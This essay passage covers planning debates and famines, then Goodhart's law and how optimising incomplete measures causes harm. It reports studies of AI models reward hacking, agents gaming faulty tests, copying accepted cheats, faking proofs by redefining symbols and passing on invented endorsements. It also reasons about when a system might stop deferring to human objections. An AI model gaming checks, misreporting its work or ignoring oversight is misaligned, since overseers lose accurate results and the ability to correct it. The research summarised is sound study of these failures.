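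A planner can work out these prices without a market, but they depend on how the planner values each product. If a panel were worth 4 points and a crate 5, the price of wood would double and the price of machine time would halve, even though nothing in the factory had changed.

*The First Algorithm for Linear Programming*, by van de Panne and Rahnama, shows that Kantorovich's method is equivalent to a version of the simplex method, the standard way to solve such problems. He shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 1975. According to Boldyrev and Düppe's *Programming the USSR*, he had to contend with orthodox economists at home and promoted his ideas cautiously after Stalin's death.

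### The socialist calculation debate

Economists had been debating since 1920 whether a planned economy could work out what to produce. That year the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that it couldn't. If the state owns all the factories, land and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner choosing between a railway and a canal could count the steel, concrete and labour each would need, but couldn't tell which would cost society more.

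The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find the prices by trial and error. They would announce a price for steel, and managers would use whichever method was cheapest at that price. If steel ran short, the planners would raise the price, and if it piled up, they would lower it. By the 1960s Lange thought a computer could do much of this by solving the equations directly.

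Friedrich Hayek's best-known answer, "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), is about how planners would get the numbers for their equations. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine is about to break or which ship has empty space. The people who have it may never have put it into words, and it may be out of date by the time a planner hears it. Market prices let people act on such knowledge without reporting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less tin without needing to know why.

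In the factory example, solving the equations is easy, but the planner also has to know that there are 80 tonnes of wood and that a panel takes two hours. The manager has a reason to hide some of the wood. The best plan with 60 tonnes scores only 260 points, so a manager who hid 20 tonnes would get an easier target and could exceed it. One Uzbek farm in Harrison's records similarly hid some of its cotton fields to make its yields look higher.

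The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010), called an early version of the famine study "a very good applied study of Mises and Hayek." The study fits Hayek better, because villagers knew in the autumn of 1959 that the harvest was poor, while the planners were using figures from earlier years. Mises's problem, how to compare the costs of steel and concrete, had little to do with the famine.

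### What AI changes

AI could make more local knowledge available to planners. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI turns unspoken skills into data that others can use and makes it possible to process far more information at once. Both changes reduce the advantage of letting the person on the spot decide. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, describes their model as one in which an organisation's headquarters can then take over decisions that used to belong to local "entrepreneurs."

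Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find early evidence largely consistent with this, but also describe conditions that still favour local control. Large firms are only a partial guide to planning a whole economy, because a firm can compare its costs with market prices set by other people's choices, and it may go bankrupt if it gets them badly wrong.

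Governments have already gained some of this knowledge from phone records in Togo and clinic reports in Sierra Leone. In China in 1959, planners with satellite images and a good crop model might have detected the poor harvest within weeks, without relying on officials who were afraid to report it. They could then have taken a share of the actual harvest instead of a fixed amount.

It is harder to observe what people could do or would prefer than what they did. A satellite can show how much grain a field produced, but not how much it would have produced if the farmers had worked harder. If an allocator takes everything above what a family needs, the family has no reason to grow more. China's planners tried to solve this by setting quotas high enough that villages would go hungry if they produced too little.

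Replacing the managers with AI agents wouldn't guarantee honest reports. The agents in AI Village passed on invented endorsements even though no one had threatened them.

### When the planner already knows

Some critics of planning think power is a bigger obstacle than information. The Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933, which killed around 6 to 10 million people, supports their view. According to Qian's Broadstreet article, the government verified that the harvest was poor, then ordered officials to fill the quotas anyway and had those who refused arrested. With a more accurate forecast, Stalin would have learned the same thing sooner. He thought peasants were using the famine to undermine him, and he feared Ukrainian nationalism. About half of those who died were Ukrainian, although Ukrainians had made up only 21% of the population.

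Qian attributes the two countries' different responses to politics. China's Communist Party depended on the support of peasants, so its leaders had more reason to stop the famine once they accepted that it was happening. Stalin's party relied more on industrial workers and could do without the peasants' support.

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that a government facing elections and a free press has strong reasons to prevent a famine, because newspapers will report it and voters can punish the government for it. An AI allocator that no one could vote out or sue would lack that pressure, and so would the people who controlled it. Hayek warned in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that whoever controls all economic resources can decide which goals other people can pursue. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise a similar concern about AI, that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political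 power.

Markets don't prevent famine by themselves. Meng and colleagues note that over 60% of famine deaths in the twentieth century were in non-market economies, so a large share were in market economies. In Bengal in 1943, many rural workers starved partly because they couldn't afford food from areas that had plenty. Money or food from the government could have saved them.

A single allocator is especially dangerous when people have no other way to get what they need. China banned markets, private grain storage and migration, so people in a village with too little grain couldn't buy more, draw on their own reserves or leave. In 1960 the government began letting households store their own food and grow sweet potatoes for themselves, and it sometimes ignored illegal trade. These changes helped people survive until the next harvest. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside,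 drawing down 30 million tons of reserves, and China began importing more grain than it exported. If one system had allocated the whole world's grain, China would have had no other country to buy from.

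## Why stronger optimisation of an incomplete measure does more harm

The Soviet whaling fleet did its damage by pursuing tonnage until the whales ran out. With a small quota, it would have done little harm. Any measure that leaves out something people value carries the same risk. Improving it a little often helps, but improving it as far as possible takes resources from everything it omits. Strong optimisation also favours options that the measure scores too highly by mistake. Researchers have seen both effects in current AI systems. Several remedies greatly reduce the problem, but none removes it.

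### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. People usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens:

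- In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so whatever scores highest probably owes part of its score to luck. If an agency ranks 100 villages by a single survey, the one that looks poorest is probably a little less poor than it looks.
- In the extremal form, the measure works in ordinary conditions but not at the extremes. Among hungry people, those who eat more are healthier, but a system that kept raising calories would eventually make people ill.
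- In the causal form, changing the measure doesn't change the goal. A metal roof is a sign that a family has money. Giving every family a metal roof would lower the poverty that a proxy means test estimates, but it would hardly change what they can afford to eat.
- In the adversarial form, other people respond to the measure. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

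Random error is unavoidable, but it mostly makes results disappointing. The other three forms can make further optimisation harmful. Manheim and Garrabrant think these forms matter especially for AI because it can put much more effort into raising a score.

### When the measure leaves something out

Suppose a clinic has 100 nurse-hours a week. It spends *m* hours on vaccinations, which the health ministry counts, and *u* hours on all other care, which nobody counts. The value of its work is ln *m* + ln *u*, so each extra hour of either kind does less good than the one before.

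| Hours on vaccinations | Hours on other care | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |

A system told to maximise vaccination hours improves the clinic until it reaches 50 hours. By 80 it has undone the whole gain, and at 99 the patients are far worse off than at the start. The measured hours keep rising throughout, so an official who watched only those would see no reason to stop. A weak system that could move only 30 hours would do more good than a strong one.

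Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this happens under fairly general conditions. In their model, a person values several features of the world, and a machine has an objective that includes only some of them. They assume that:

- the person always prefers more of each feature, and the objective rewards more of every feature it includes;
- the features compete for limited resources, so that beyond some point, more of one means less of another;
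- pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, for example because each extra unit of a feature is worth less and less compared with what it costs;
- at least one omitted feature can fall low enough to do serious harm;
- the machine keeps raising its score as far as it can.

The person then eventually becomes worse off than at the start, and if the omitted feature can fall without limit, so can the person's wellbeing. The main step of the proof is to suppose that the machine settles while some omitted feature is still above its minimum. The machine could then raise its score by cutting that feature slightly and spending the freed resources on something included in its score, so it could not have finished optimising.

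Choosing different features to count doesn't prevent the harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a system that recommends posts care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the objective included, the total value of all four eventually fell below its starting point.

The proof doesn't show how soon this happens, and a ministry might stop at 60 hours. Its assumptions also fail in some real cases. If an hour of vaccination were always worth twice an hour of other care, 100 hours of vaccination would be the right choice. Sierra Leone's system divides medicines the agency already has, so it can't raise its score by taking nurses or money away from other care.

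*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares this problem to the one employers face when they pay staff for the part of the job they can measure. Unlike a system that only follows its objective, though, an employee may get tired or embarrassed well before reaching 99 hours.

### Picking the best of many options

A measure that omits nothing can still mislead if it contains errors. Suppose an agency estimates how many people each of 100 possible programmes would lift out of poverty. Each would actually lift 1,000, but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 200. The highest estimate will typically be about 1,500, because choosing the highest selects the largest overestimate. With ten programmes, it would be about 1,300, and with a thousand, about 1,650.

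*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula. If the options are equally good, the winner's score is too high on average by

*σ* × *m_N*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors and *m_N* is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.5 for 10 options, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

This is the "optimizer's curse." *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) credits the idea to Smith and Winkler and applies it to AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that test well. A change whose harm equals the test's typical error will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time. An agency has the same problem if it adopts every reform that does well in one small trial.

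Searching is still worthwhile when the programmes differ in their true results. If those results vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 100 programmes appears to be about 710 people better than average but is actually about 355 better. The agency should still choose it, but expect half the estimated advantage.

The exaggeration is harder to notice when predictions are used both to choose the allocation and to evaluate it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this for systems that send refugees to the cities where a model predicts they will find work. In a simulation where no assignment could do better than a random one, a standard method still estimated that its assignments raised employment by about 60%. That is within the range of gains, 22% to 75%, that published studies of real refugees had reported.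 The real gains may still be above zero. After seeing the critique, one of the original teams produced new estimates that don't rely on predicted outcomes, and Bastani and colleagues accept that these establish a gain.

A review of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported benefits from data-driven decisions found that all but two had used predictions to evaluate the decisions. Training separate models to make and evaluate the decisions doesn't solve this, because both can make the same mistake about people for whom there is little data. A safer method is to take people whom officials assigned at random and look only at those who were sent where the new rule would have sent them. This needs a lot of data, since most people will have been sent somewhere else.

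### Rare, very large errors

Suppose a register lists a million households, and in one record in 10,000 a clerk has left digits off the family's income, so that a comfortable household seems to live on almost nothing. If an agency pays the 100,000 households that look poorest, these 100 families receive 0.1% of the payments. If it has money for only 100 households, being more selective makes the list worse, because nearly all of the money could go to these families.

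*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses how the true value of the top-scoring options changes as selection gets stricter. If the score's errors are normally distributed, stricter selection keeps helping, although the score slowly becomes less informative among the top options. If very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, and there is a limit to how good an option can be, the true value rises at first and then falls until choosing by score is no better than choosing at random.

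They offer a rough guide for errors of this dangerous kind. Under it, a score with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal is safe only for selecting the top 49% or more. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The guide is far too strict for many real measures. Togo's phone-based scores had a correlation of only 0.41 with the results they predicted, and still did better than choosing by area.

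Stricter selection can do the most harm when the largest measurement errors come with the worst outcomes. In 1958, anyone who used reported harvests to find China's best-run province would have favoured the provinces that exaggerated most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when errors and outcomes are related in this way, there is no limit to how bad the result of stricter selection can be, even if the errors average zero.

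### When a measure is safe to push

Some errors in a measure do no harm. If a survey understates every household's income by 10 cents a day, it still ranks them correctly, so an agency that pays the poorest 1,000 will pay the right people. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the harm depends on whether the errors favour particular choices.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that optimising a measure harder can keep increasing true value if the measure's errors are unrelated to true value and very large errors are rare enough. They examined two models that score chatbots' answers and found no clear sign of very large errors, but they doubt that errors are unrelated to true value in practice.

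A measure is fairly safe to optimise strongly if it covers everything that competes for the same resources, its errors don't depend on what the system chooses, very large errors are rare, and nobody can profit by distorting it. Sierra Leone's measure of unmet demand does well on the first condition, but clinic workers who sell the free medicines can distort it. A poverty rate meets these conditions poorly because it ignores how far below the poverty line people are.

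### AI systems that exploit their scores

Developers often train an AI model by having another model score its answers and rewarding high scores. If the model being trained exploits flaws in the scoring, this is called reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that as training on an imperfect score continues, the quality of the answers rises and then falls.

The same pattern appears in medical advice. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to satisfy a list of criteria for each question, as judged by a cheap AI model. A stronger model not used in training also graded the answers. On a separate set of medical questions, the score from the cheap model rose to 72%, while the score from the stronger model peaked at 31% after about 240 training steps and then declined. On science questions, the stronger model's score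 fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

A better checker solves only part of this problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a panel of three leading models reviewed the criteria that a checker had newly marked as satisfied. Over the medical training, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak checker and stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one.

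But the criteria were themselves incomplete. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Even with the strong checker, the model learned to write longer answers with more false claims. Judges preferred its medical answers to the untrained model's on 86% of questions when they used the criteria, but the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.1 points, while factual correctness dropped by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

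All these graders were AI models, so the "true" quality is an estimate. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using a task with an exact check. After 150 steps of training against one flawed checker, the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the checker's score was 0.940. Training against a checker with a different kind of flaw did no harm, which is consistent with the theory.

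Training models to reason seems to make them exploit flaws more often. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after such training and found that the rate of exploitation rose by 32% to 170%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes another pair, in which the rate was 0.6% for one model and 13.9% for its sibling. It also warns against concluding that larger models cheat more in general, because the rates depend heavily on the task.

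Learning to cheat can also affect a model's other behaviour. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated ones.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Worldwide allocation would probably take many agents, and agents can learn from each other to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, with each experiment's design fixed in advance. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code to return the answer the faulty test expected. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the faulty test, or stop and report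 the fault.

In some experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, with each program marked as accepted or rejected. These results come from several experiments with the same OpenAI model:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
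| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

In new teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round without any example. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading that sentence, compared with only 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such sentence.

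Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in every network. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds instead of 30%. Warnings worked best before anyone had approved the cheat. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted.

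The experiments are weaker evidence of how often this would happen outside the laboratory, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and about 80% of the agents were copies of one model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, though another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model. No agent cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

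An aid agency could easily create similar conditions, for example if its agents shared a log of which enrolments the payment system had approved. One invented household marked "approved" might be enough for other agents to copy.

Something similar happened among 100 research agents at Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Nobody had checked whether the computer-verified proofs still proved the intended statements.

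### More complete measures

The most direct remedy is to count what the measure leaves out. If the ministry counted both kinds of nurse-hours and weighted them correctly, its system would choose 50 of each and stay there. But recording the uncounted care would cost money and take nurses away from patients.

Better measurement helps. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical tasks, the stronger checker cut the loss of overall quality by more than half. Yang and colleagues got a further improvement with little extra effort by randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying any one of them. Late in training, the model's science score was up to 7 points higher than without this change, although it still fell from its peak. An auditor who checks different outcomes each month uses the same idea.

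Neither method protects something that isn't on the list, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result holds as long as at least one important thing is missing. Items that are easy to write down also tend to crowd out the rest, as happened in the medical criteria, which had long lists of facts to include. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) considers metrics useful but thinks some distortion is unavoidable.

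### Hard limits

A law could require the clinic to keep at least 30 hours for other care. The system could then assign at most 70 hours to vaccinations, which is worth 7.65 and still better than the starting point. The ministry could set such a limit without knowing the best balance, and inspectors could check it easily.

Limits can also block improvements. A minimum of 80 hours would have kept the clinic where it started. Knowing what to protect is a harder problem, because a designer who forgot to count something may also forget to protect it.

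Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider forbidding the system to change anything outside its objective, which would protect even the things its designers forgot. Any gain in its score would then be a real gain. But the clinic has no spare hours, so the system could add hours of vaccinations only by reducing other care, which this limit forbids.

Developers often use a looser limit, which penalises a model for behaving very differently from how it did before training. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the measure can contain very large errors. A system can then behave normally almost all the time and still reach an enormous average score by occasionally exploiting one of those errors.

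### Stopping early

The system could also stop while it is still doing good. At the clinic, stopping anywhere between 20 and 80 hours of vaccinations gives a better result than at the start, so the timing doesn't have to be exact. But the measure doesn't show when to stop. In each of Mahmoud and colleagues' four main runs, the training score was highest at or near the end, even when quality had peaked much earlier. They found a better signal in the model's own probabilities, which peaked within 100 steps of the best point, but this signal works only for language models.

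A ministry would need a separate measure that the system never tries to improve, such as a yearly health survey. *SpecBench* (2026) does this for programming agents by comparing their scores on visible and hidden tests. The ministry would have to pay for the survey and resist making it the new target.

Another way to limit optimisation is to choose at random among good options instead of always taking the top one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this might help because typical options stay within the range where the measure works, while "optimizing too hard" leads outside it. But when the precaution is unnecessary, it can sacrifice much of the benefit. Suppose the scores of 1,000 plans have a correlation of 0.9 with true value and only normally distributed errors. Picking at random from the top 49% then gives up about three quarters of the gain from picking the top-scoring plan.

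Raising the minimum acceptable score would recover some of that gain, but it would also bring back the danger. Kwa and colleagues prove that if very large errors are common enough, accepting any option above a very high score does no better than choosing at random.

### Systems that ask

The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building systems that are unsure what people want and treat people's choices as evidence of what they want. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that such a system would have a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off, because an objection would suggest that its plan was wrong.

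Suppose an AI system is evaluating a plan to close small clinics to staff a hospital. It estimates a 60% chance that the plan would do 10 units of good and a 40% chance that it would do 12 units of harm. Going ahead is worth 1.2 units on average (6 − 4.8). Asking someone who knows whether the plan would help is worth 6 units on average, because that person would approve it only if it would.

If the person is wrong 30% of the time, asking is still worth about 2.8. If they are wrong more than 44% of the time, ignoring them has a higher expected value. A system could therefore stop listening to people if it underestimated their judgement or was wrongly certain of its objective.

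Asking is slow, and no official could answer a separate question about each of a million households. For worldwide allocation, it is also unclear whom to ask. A Belgian who would pay and a Malawian who would receive may give opposite answers, and knowing what each wants wouldn't settle whose wishes should count for more. Basing the decision on votes, as with the sharing rule in the investment game, favours the majority. People can also object only to what they notice, so an official who never met the clinic's other patients might approve 99 hours of vaccinations.

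### Regular revision

People could keep changing the objective instead of looking for one that is right for ever. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest counting whatever currently does the most good for the resources it uses. At 20 hours of vaccinations and 80 of other care, an extra hour of vaccination is worth four times as much as an extra hour of other care, so the ministry would count vaccinations. At 50 and 50 the two are worth the same, and the ministry would stop. If the system had already gone on to 60 and 40, the ministry could count other care until the hours were equal again.

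They prove that each round leaves people better off if the system doesn't waste the resources it takes from things the measure leaves out, and moves slowly enough for people to react. If the system might waste resources, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately, which achieves nothing.

Revising the measure is probably the most practical protection for an allocator, but it needs timely data on what the measure leaves out. A system could move staff or money within a day, while a household survey might not show the effects for a year. Officials would have to slow the system down to match the surveys, so some people would wait longer for help. Each revision may also help less than the last. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining a scoring model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but by less each time. Revision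 also can't help if the people in charge want to keep a target they know is doing harm, as Stalin did.

### Appeals

Appeals bring in facts that the system doesn't have. A family can report that it has lost its harvest, which can't be inferred from its roof and radio, and a few hundred similar appeals could reveal a fault in the formula.

Suppose a programme wrongly refuses 100,000 families and one in five of them appeals. At half an hour each, reviewing the 20,000 appeals would take 10,000 hours, about a year's work for five or six people. A large programme could afford that. But the other 80,000 families would still get nothing, and many may be unable to read the refusal letter or may not know that anyone considered them. Officials could find some of these families by also checking a random sample of those who didn't appeal.

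Appeals are also better at correcting mistakes in applying a rule than at correcting the rule itself. A reviewer can add a missing blood test to a liver patient's record, but can't count years of survival after the fifth if the score excludes them. To include those years, someone with the power to change the score has to read the appeals.

### The cost of not optimising

No system's error rate includes the people who die because aid was badly divided. Sierra Leone's old spreadsheet also relied on an imperfect measure, so refusing to adopt another imperfect measure would only have kept the old one in place. In Kenya, a health subsidy for the poor went mostly to wealthier people, although no AI was involved. A new system should have to do better than the existing one, but it shouldn't have to match a perfect objective, because nobody can write one down.

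Waiting for better evidence also does harm, though the harm can be small. The districts outside Sierra Leone's trial waited only about three months. A government that insisted on years of trials would have left many more patients without medicine.

This is a strong argument where the current allocation is bad and the first improvements are large, but it does not support pushing a measure to its limit. Leaving the clinic at 20 hours of vaccinations misses a real improvement, but going past 80 leaves its patients worse off than they were at 20.
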